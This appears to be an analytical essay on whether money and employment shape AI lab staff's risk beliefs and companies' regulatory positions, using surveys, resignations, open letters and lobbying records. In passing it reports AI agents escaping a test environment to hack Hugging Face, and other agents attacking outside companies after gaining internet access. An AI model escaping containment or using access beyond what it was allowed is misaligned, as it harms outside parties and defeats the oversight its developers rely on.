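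The labels "industry" and "academia" are also poor guides to who has money at stake. Some professors consult for AI companies or depend on their grants, while many company researchers have nothing to do with frontier AI. Suppose that having a stake in a frontier lab makes people ten percentage points less likely to worry. If 30% of academics and 50% of company researchers have such a stake, the difference between the two groups will be only

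(0.5 − 0.3) × 10 = 2 percentage points.

That is about the size of several gaps in the London survey. Small differences between sectors are therefore weak evidence that interest doesn't strongly affect the people with the most to gain. A better survey would ask respondents which company they work for and whether they have shares, consulting fees or grants.

### Following the same people

One-off surveys give only weak evidence about whether selection or influence explains researchers' views. If working in the field gradually made researchers less worried, senior researchers should be less worried than junior ones. Grace and her colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of how likely extremely bad outcomes are. But worried researchers may have left the field over the years, and senior researchers started their careers when people thought differently about AI.

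A panel study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, could better separate differences that existed before people were hired from those that appeared later. It would recruit doctoral students before they looked for jobs and survey them every year wherever they went. Suppose that, before anyone is hired, future lab researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average and future academics put it at 12%. Three years later, the averages are 9% and 17%. Selection accounts for the original four-point gap. The other four points appeared after people started work, since the academics' estimate rose by five points and the lab researchers' by only one.

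The study would need a fairly large sample. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 16σ² / *d*²,

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. Answers to Grace's first extinction question had a standard deviation of 23 points, so a single survey would need about 340 people in each group to detect a difference of five points. A panel compares each person with her earlier self, which removes much of the variation. If answers from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.7, the standard deviation of the changes would be about 18 points, and about 200 people in each group would be enough. The organisers would have to recruit more at the start, because some would drop out.

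The panel would still have to distinguish influence from better information. One way is to include forecasts that can soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a LEAP survey from the spring of 2026 that asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. If lab researchers did better than academics on questions like this, their different views on longer-term risks would deserve more weight, though skill at predicting capabilities might not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

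People who leave a lab would provide another test. A researcher who resigns keeps most of what she learned there but loses the salary and daily contact with her colleagues. If her estimate of the danger changed while she worked at the lab and stays the same after she leaves, the change is more likely to have come from what she learned. If it drifts back towards what she thought before she joined, the job itself probably contributed to the change.

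## Letters, resignations and equity at AI companies

Since 2023, employees of frontier AI labs have resigned over fears about AI and signed protest letters. An employee who resigns can lose her salary, her shares and some of her friends, and one who signs a letter may annoy the people who decide on her next promotion. Expressing the same fears in a survey carries no such risk. What these employees gave up and what they kept helps show whether they mean what they say and whether their positions follow their financial interests.

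### What a sacrifice can prove

Economists call an act a costly signal if it is convincing because it would be too expensive to fake. Suppose that a researcher who privately thinks AI is safe would gain *g* by posing as a worried one, perhaps through publicity or a new job. A researcher who really is worried values acting on her fear at *v*. An act that costs *c* tells them apart only if

*g* < *c* < *v*.

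A resignation that forfeits $1 million would deter someone faking concern about safety if they expected to gain $200,000 from the attention, but not if they expected a new job worth $2 million. Posting on social media would not deter them in either case. Drake Thomas, a safety employee at Anthropic, posted that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. Nobody had offered him that trade, though he may well have meant what he wrote.

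Pessimism reduces the sacrifice of giving up equity, because shares are worth nothing to an owner who dies before spending the money. Someone who puts the chance of that at 10% should value her shares about 10% lower, and someone who puts it at 70% should value them 70% lower. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments or labs intervene. If he resigned, he would give up much less by his own reckoning than a less pessimistic colleague with the same number of shares.

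Even perfect proof of sincerity should have a limited effect on a listener. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous and that 60% of researchers are sincere. Suppose also that sincere researchers warn about 80% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, because the evidence is hard to read, while insincere researchers warn about every model. A warning then raises her estimate of the danger only to about 26%. If a resignation convinces her that this researcher is sincere, her estimate rises to 33%. A bigger sacrifice couldn't raise it further, because her remaining doubt is about the researcher's judgement. People have gone to prison for contradictory beliefs, so some of them must have been sincere and wrong.

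### OpenAI's staff letter and its exit agreements

After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and he returned. The crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares to investors that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, so the signers had a financial reason to want him back. Refusing to sign was also awkward when more than nine in ten colleagues had signed. The letter shows that staff wanted Altman back, but it is almost no evidence of what they thought about AI's dangers.

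According to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*, the news site Vox revealed in 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to choose between promising not to disparage the company and risking their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had removed it from recent exit documents. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, had refused to sign, even though he said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

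It is hard to learn anything from the silence of people who left OpenAI while these agreements were in use. They may have thought the company was safe, or they may have wanted to keep their shares.

A few weeks after the revelation, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns, to give them an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, to allow open criticism, and to stop using agreements that forbid it. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, according to The Hill. Signing anonymously was less risky, so those six signatures are weaker evidence of sincerity, but it also suggests that the six thought criticism could damage their careers. Meeting the demands would protect the signers and also benefit the public, which has few other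 ways to learn what happens inside a lab.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces their successors. The signers asked for the means to slow it down if that becomes necessary, so someone could consistently sign the statement and oppose any slowdown in 2026.

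Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 names a day later, and the programmer Willison gives a figure of 1,324. The list later reached 1,386.

Signing the letter was unusually safe for lab employees. Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work. An OpenAI employee who signed was therefore agreeing with her employer, and at Anthropic, refusing may have taken more nerve than signing. The Irish Times reported that by September some lab staff were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

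About a hundred times as many people signed this letter as signed "Right to Warn". Much of the difference is probably due to the lower risk to signers and the milder request, so it doesn't mean that a hundred times as many people were worried. Events had also changed opinions. Earlier in July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

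The share of staff who signed depends on whom one counts. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, guessed that the 1,386 names were 8–10% of all frontier-lab employees, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Her guess implies a total workforce of between

1,386 / 0.10 = 13,860 and 1,386 / 0.08 = 17,325.

Google and Meta each employ far more people than that, so she presumably left out those who don't work on advanced AI. A narrower definition would raise the share. If only 5,000 people did technical research and all the signers were among them, 28% of those researchers would have signed.

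Even knowing the exact share of employees who signed would not show how many were worried. Suppose 9% signed and all of them were worried. If half of the worried employees signed, then 18% of all employees were worried. If only one in five signed, then 45% were. But some signers may have been following their bosses, which would make both figures too high.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave up more by resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 than he would have by signing a letter. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he moved to Anthropic because it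 had a better reputation for safety.

He could have waited two months, collected the shares and given the same warning. A person who cared mainly about money would probably have waited, so his conduct counts against a simple financial explanation. He told interviewers that the cost had barely affected his decision.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still owned equity in OpenAI. His warning could have raised the value of that equity if Ng is right that talk of extinction helps to sell AI, or lowered it if such talk mainly frightens customers.

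The content of Coxon's criticism is more informative than his holdings. He accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, whereas an OpenAI shareholder who wanted to hurt a rival would have attacked only Anthropic. In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he was if anything harder on OpenAI, writing that many people there had not really absorbed the risks. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing anyway because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

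None of this shows that he was right. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared what the pressure to race would do later, so his testimony is mainly a forecast by someone who knew the technology well, not a report of misconduct. He also described the decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that "eventually kind of snapped", and he had moved from training models to safety research only a week earlier. This is good evidence that he was distressed, but weaker evidence that he had estimated the danger carefully.

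According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, Coxon's comments attracted more than 150 million views and the attention of prominent lawmakers. But this attention could have motivated him only if he expected it, and hardly anyone who announces a resignation can expect that many readers.

### The company of other leavers

People who resigned after Coxon had a better idea of how the public would respond. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he admitted that such resignations had become "something of a cliché" and wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues".

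A researcher who leaves an AI company may lose standing in one group but regain much of it in another. Kokotajlo now campaigns on AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, is chief scientist of a non-profit called Resolution. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is managing director of Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible moral status of AI systems. In Tajfel and Turner's terms, they may have left a group whose reputation troubled them for one they thought better of. A researcher whose friends already work in AI safety might even find it harder to stay at a lab than to leave.

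This explanation has limits. A non-profit job is unlikely to make up for equity in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so leavers usually still lose money. They also don't all repeat the same message. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), an NPR interview, Robinson said that losing control of AI worried him most, but that he thought it was "still a little ways out". He wanted labs to adopt the kind of backup systems that airports and nuclear power stations use, so that a single human mistake can't cause a disaster. That would give work to engineers from other industries, which doesn't fit well with the idea that he was trying to win more control for AI researchers.

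### Staff who stay and object

Worried employees can also organise without leaving. After Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". Employees who resign use up this leverage all at once. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, attributes it to companies' fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep the people they need.

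Staying at a lab is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks its work is safe. No single employee can improve humanity's chances by the one point that Thomas had in mind. If a researcher believes that her resignation would barely change the risk but that her work reduces it a little, she has a good reason to stay even if the risk terrifies her. SMARTmania reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. But Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade Research, left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight.

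Nanda's reason for staying also lets him keep his salary, so it deserves the same scrutiny as any other convenient belief. Employees who give this reason could write down in advance what would make them leave, such as their lab releasing a model that failed a particular safety test. If that happened and they found a new reason to stay, self-interest or loyalty would become a more likely explanation.

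Nanda and Ladish both appear in the interviews that Palisade filmed with current and former lab staff. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says participants insisted their fears were sincere and not marketing. Current employees took a real risk by appearing on camera, without hundreds of co-signers or a chief executive's signature to protect them. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the labs were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

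Participants also said that labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. If so, employees who urge caution lose professional standing even when they keep their jobs, which gives ambitious people a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. But safety staff, who were over-represented among the participants, have an interest in saying that employers undervalue safety work. People in many jobs that involve saying no to colleagues, such as auditing, might make the same complaint. Labs could test the claim by comparing the promotions, bonuses and computing power that safety researchers receive with those of equally experienced colleagues who build models.

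### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. All three had recently publicly criticised OpenAI or the industry. Wang had warned about the race towards self-improving AI, and Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

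Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI suspected three researchers of leaking the internal designs of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt. All three deny sharing secrets, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak says OpenAI told him he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that the company had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her she lost hers because she had accessed an executive's email. She says she opened it by mistake and reported it within minutes.

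OpenAI's research leaders said that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers described, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that this denial is weak evidence because, if OpenAI had been retaliating, it would have had strong incentives not to admit it. The researchers' denials have a similar weakness, since people who had leaked secrets would probably deny it too. The three say they never received a written explanation. A written explanation that outsiders could check would be better evidence than either side's denials.

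Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they seem to have made speaking up riskier. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If he is right, silence at OpenAI is now weaker evidence that employees are content. Staff who still criticise the company publicly take a bigger risk than they did in July, so their criticism is better evidence that they mean it.

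### Dissent that nobody sees

Some employees object only in private, so an outsider would assume they are satisfied. In early 2024, staff at several unnamed labs described their concerns to Gladstone AI, a company writing a report for the US State Department. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* reports that many of them expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

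Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that, months before the Hugging Face hack, two employees emailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The emails are better evidence of sincerity than most open letters, because the employees had no public audience to impress. The later hack, unlike the personal risk they took, is also evidence that they were right.

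thezvi calls Coxon's resignation the tipping point of a "preference cascade", in which private doubts can become public very quickly. Suppose ten worried employees will each speak only after a certain number of other people have: one for the first employee, two for the second, and so on up to ten. At the start, nobody speaks. Then a colleague resigns publicly. The first employee joins him, which is enough for the second, and soon all ten have spoken, although none of them has become more worried.

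Some employees use open letters to make their positions known to each other. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes one that called for limits on military AI. The signers accused officials of dividing the companies with a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

The burst of alarm in September 2026 was therefore probably larger than the change in what lab staff believed. Some of the change was real, because researchers at three labs had been meeting since the July hack to discuss whether they could control what they were building. But once alarm is popular among colleagues, employees who think it overblown may keep quiet, and some who join in may be less worried than they sound.

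### Sincere confidence in one's own lab

Most employees keep their jobs and their shares. The mock lawsuit and the auditing experiments suggest that many of them could sincerely come to believe that their own lab is the safest, rather than staying for the money despite knowing the danger. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people there justify pushing ahead.

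According to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Anthropic's researchers at first took the Hugging Face hack, a rival's failure, as proof that their own approach was safer. That conclusion soon looked much weaker. In late July, the company disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies too, after Anthropic and a testing partner had accidentally given them internet access. Equity and loyalty could both explain the researchers' mistake, but so could selection, because people who already thought Anthropic safer, as Coxon did, were more likely to work there.

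Company loyalty does not stop some employees from sharing outside critics' suspicion that executives follow their own interests. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, which relays reporting by Axios, says that multiple employees of frontier AI companies fear their executives will choose profit over safety when deciding whether to release new models.

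Personnel records could show how much money matters. If equity keeps worried people in their jobs, few should resign over safety in the weeks before their shares vest, and more should resign just afterwards. The same pattern should appear around the first date on which staff can sell shares on the stock market. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years, and she presumes they had received their stock, which would fit this prediction. Coxon is an exception, which refutes the claim that money decides everything but doesn't show how much it matters to the average employee.

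Even a clear pattern would show only that money affects when people leave. Researchers could test whether it also affects what they believe by asking the same employees about AI's dangers before and after they sell their shares.

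## Companies' policy positions and their commercial interests

Companies' policy positions are easier to trace than their employees' beliefs. Companies write to lawmakers, answer regulators' requests for comment, hire lobbyists and pay for election campaigns, and much of this is on the public record. Companies also exist partly to make money, so if interests shape safety positions anywhere, they should shape companies' positions. Economists have theorised for more than 50 years about what companies want from regulation, and AI companies' behaviour can help test those theories.

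### Why a company might want rules

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries and occupations seek regulation because the state can make them richer by subsidising them, keeping out competitors, holding back substitutes for their products or letting them fix prices. He concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly for their benefit. This is now the standard idea of regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase.

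ProMarket (2021), an economics website, explains why Stigler expected producers to beat consumers. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $2 a year each and earns four companies $40 million a year each. The country loses $40 million a year overall. But each company has good reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, while hardly any consumer would spend an evening fighting it to save $2.

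Stigler probably overstated his case. Another ProMarket article lists his "as a rule" claim as the first of five weaknesses. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a milder version, which the economist Sam Peltzman defends. He argues that even a rule that makes people safer on balance can weaken competition, because large firms can afford the paperwork more easily than small ones. His examples are drug trials and the American banking reforms of 2010, after which many small banks closed.

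Two other economists, Steven Salop and David Scheffman, showed how a company could profit from this by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year. A company with sales of $10 billion barely notices, but a start-up with sales of $20 million loses half its income and may close. If the large company takes over $30 million of the start-ups' sales and keeps half of that as profit, it gains $15 million and ends up $5 million ahead. In general, a company gains from a rule when

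*mS* > *c*,

where *S* is the sales it takes from rivals, *m* is its profit margin on them and *c* is its own cost of complying. If the rule exempts small developers, there are few sales to take from them, and the large company has much less reason to want it.

Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* added a reason why such rules can be popular. According to Ballotpedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, he observed that limits on alcohol sales were supported both by Baptists, who argued that drinking was wrong, and by bootleggers, who benefited from that argument because they made money selling alcohol illegally. In a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle says that industry wants protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully designed rule can provide this while seeming to serve only the public. In *Bootleggers and Baptists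 in Retrospect*, he later described the theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen cast AI safety advocates as Baptists and some AI executives as bootleggers. The comparison fits opponents of regulation equally well. The Baptists on that side are academics and hobbyists who believe software should be free, and the bootleggers could be companies that give models away or invest in companies that do. The Baptists on either side may still be right.

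The table applies the three theories to AI. Open-weight developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run or modify it.

| | Stigler's theory | Bootleggers and Baptists | Raising rivals' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market leaders | Ask for licences or other limits on entry | Back safety advocates' proposals that also protect their sales | Accept expensive rules that hurt rivals more |
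| Challengers | Oppose limits on entry | Side with campaigners for competition | Oppose rules with high fixed costs or ask for exemptions |
| Open-weight developers | Ask for exemptions or subsidies | Side with campaigners for free software | Oppose liability for copies that others modify |
| Investors | Want rules that protect the companies they own | Fund whichever cause suits their investments | Oppose rules that burden start-ups, if they own start-ups |

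A simpler theory is that companies dislike rules because rules cost money. Most AI policy experts seem to have this in mind when they worry about industry influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with such experts, conducted in January and February 2024. It counts something as capture only if a policy harms the public interest and industry influence caused it, which excludes lobbying that fails or that leads to a good law.

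Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Market competition came up in only three interviews. One expert said AI companies weren't trying to build barriers to competition because they had yet to sell their products successfully. They have since done so, and that reason no longer holds. Another said the theory "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already keeps nearly everybody out. This is a better reason, though it doesn't cover open-weight models, which a small company can adapt cheaply.

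The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for rules. Some companies may care about public safety. A company may also want to look good while a competitor is doing something unpopular, or want the law to require what it already does, so that competitors have to spend money on it too. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the study records what well-informed outsiders suspected about companies' motives.

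### Positions on the same laws

Comparing companies' positions on the same measures is a better test than collecting quotations. California's SB 1047 would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Federal pre-emption would stop states from passing such laws. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it never became law. The last measure to compare is a set of proposals made in September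 2026 to slow the development of the most advanced models.

The table tests the prediction that companies oppose binding state laws and support pre-emption because both positions save them money. It also tests the prediction that the leading companies support the slowdown, because it would help them stay ahead, and that the others oppose it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) |
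|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial position | Leader; sells access to closed models | Former challenger, now a leader; sells closed models, mainly to businesses | Sells advertising, cloud computing and AI; owns part of Anthropic | Sells advertising; has given many models away | Owns stakes in start-ups, some of them open-weight |
| SB 1047 | Opposed; fits | Asked for changes, then gave lukewarm support; fails | Opposed; fits | Opposed; fits | Opposed; fits |
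| SB 53 | Wanted compliance with federal or EU rules to count instead; mostly fits | Endorsed; fails | Its trade groups opposed; fits | Its trade groups opposed, but Meta called the final law a positive step; mixed | Criticised; fits |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed the final law; fails | Welcomed the final law; fails | Its trade groups opposed; fits | Its trade groups opposed; fits | Opposed; fits |
| Federal pre-emption, 2025 | Supported; fits | Opposed the moratorium; fails | Supported; fits | Supported; fits | Supported; fits |
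| Slowdown, 2026 | Supported; fits | Supported; fits | Signed a voluntary accord; unclear | Suggested it was unnecessary; fits | Argued against slowing AI in 2023; fits |

The table omits California's SB 813 because it is hard to find a firm public position on it from any of the five companies. The bill would let private bodies certify AI developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes private governance as an alternative to a central regulator. All three theories suggest that large developers should like SB 813, especially if they could influence the certifiers, so determined opposition from them would be evidence against all three.

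Anthropic accounts for four of the five clear failures in the table. OpenAI is the most useful comparison because SB 53 would have cost the two companies about the same. In 2025 they sold similar products to similar customers, and both already published safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill while OpenAI looked for a way to comply with different rules instead, and their costs can't explain that difference.

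Anthropic's reputation for caution may well help it sell to businesses and recruit researchers, which would have given it more to gain than OpenAI from endorsing SB 53. That would fit the interest theory, but Anthropic would have this interest because of its earlier position on safety, so the interest couldn't fully explain that position.

The evidence fits the theory about costs better than the theories about barriers. OpenAI, the market leader in 2024, opposed SB 1047, the strictest of the three state bills, while Elon Musk, whose company xAI was trying to catch up, supported it. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described industry attempts to raise the computing thresholds in the EU's AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Companies that wanted to burden smaller rivals would have asked for lower thresholds. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier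 Artificial Intelligence* observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, whose jobs or profits AI threatens, might try to capture an AI regulator too.

Open-weight developers behaved much as the theories predict. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) reports that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wanted exceptions for open-source models throughout SB 1047. Google had earlier asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, and the final law exempts much of it. The companies say that open models spread innovation. That could be true even though it also serves their commercial interests, and many academics with no commercial stake agree.

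A company's stated reasons, like its interests, can be tested against its conduct. In 2024, Dario Amodei argued that the science of evaluating AI was so young that California should not "legislate too prescriptively, too early". If he meant it, Anthropic should have supported a less prescriptive bill, and a year later it did, endorsing SB 53. If OpenAI objected to state laws because AI rules should be national, as it said, it should have welcomed binding national rules. In March 2025 it instead asked Washington to override state laws while keeping the federal government's dealings with AI companies voluntary, so on that occasion its stated reason fitted its conduct less well.

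### Money for elections

Companies can endorse a bill in a press release for almost nothing, so their political spending may be better evidence of what they want. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them.

The largest AI campaign group, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other donors. It wants a single national policy instead of different state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own campaign groups. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

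Leading the Future's spending fits the interests of Andreessen Horowitz, whose start-ups would find it expensive to follow 50 sets of rules. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act while its president, Brockman, was helping to pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. He gave the money personally, so OpenAI did not contradict itself, but someone trying to predict what the company would do might still give his donation more weight than its statement.

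Anthropic's $20 million donation could work both for and against its interests. It could help elect people who will regulate the company, but Anthropic also had enemies in Washington, including David Sacks, and needed allies there. Rules like those in SB 53 would also require its competitors to do what it already does. The donation would be better evidence of concern about safety if Anthropic kept supporting candidates who proposed rules it found expensive.

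### OpenAI from licensing to a delayed listing

OpenAI's positions have changed enough over time to show how well its interests explain them. In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the licences. OpenAI led the market and would almost certainly have received a licence, so the proposal looked like the barrier to entry that Stigler described. But OpenAI also proposed to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold, so licensing would have burdened mainly other rich companies, which could afford it.

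In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). He was therefore supporting a hypothetical licence while resisting a law that was close to being adopted. Wei and colleagues, citing earlier reporting, note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less keen in private. This is what we would expect if companies were speaking strategically, but someone can also want regulation in general and sincerely think that a particular law is bad.

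By 2025, OpenAI's emphasis had changed. In a March submission to the US government, it warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May, Altman took nearly the opposite position from his 2023 proposal, telling another Senate committee that it would be disastrous for American leadership if companies needed government approval before releasing their models.

Two things had changed in between. The new Trump administration disliked AI regulation, and Chinese competitors were catching up. Abiri reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. An American licence does not bind a Chinese company, so it would have raised OpenAI's costs without raising those of some of its fastest-improving rivals. The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that OpenAI would then lose interest in licensing. But someone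 who cared only about safety might also have changed their mind if they thought Chinese developers were less careful.

OpenAI moved back towards supporting regulation in September 2026, when Reuters reported that it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI would also delay its stock market listing. The company said this was because its models had become more dangerous. The timing supports this explanation, because OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

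The hack also changed OpenAI's interests by making regulation more likely, since a company that expects rules would rather help write them. A national law could also replace the state laws that OpenAI wanted the federal government to override in 2025. OpenAI has fairly consistently preferred national rules to state ones, but it has changed its view of how strict those rules should be, so the theory has to explain that change.

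The delayed listing is harder to attribute to greed. Delaying usually has a financial cost, because a listing raises money and lets employees and early investors cash in. But OpenAI could still raise money privately, and investors might have paid less for shares in a company whose agents had recently attacked another business, so waiting may have been both cautious and profitable.

### Anthropic from its founding to the stock market

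Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted, though some former employees said that personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, so its concern about safety can't have started as a way to protect sales. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community.

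In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. The promise had little effect on its business at the time. Yew and Judge quote the company's assurance that the policy would "not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt availability of our products". A theory of self-interest predicts that a company will keep such a promise until doing so hurts its business.

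Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, when competition was fierce and its models were far more capable. Under the new policy, according to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become more dangerous. The argument is serious, and some people without shares in Anthropic accept it, but the company could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. Stronger competition might have changed its judgement of the facts, increased its temptation to break the pledge, or both.

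Within a few weeks of giving up one costly commitment, Anthropic stood by another. It refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with the government and with military contractors. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* reports that a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March.

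The profit motive explains Anthropic's decision not to keep its pause pledge much better than it explains the refusal. The refusal may have pleased customers and staff, and so hurt its business less than it seemed to, but Anthropic couldn't have been sure that it would. Keeping the pledge could have stopped the company from competing at all, whereas the dispute threatened only part of its business. Anthropic may therefore be willing to give up some money for its principles, but not its place at the frontier. Its leaders would say that it needs that place to make AI safer.

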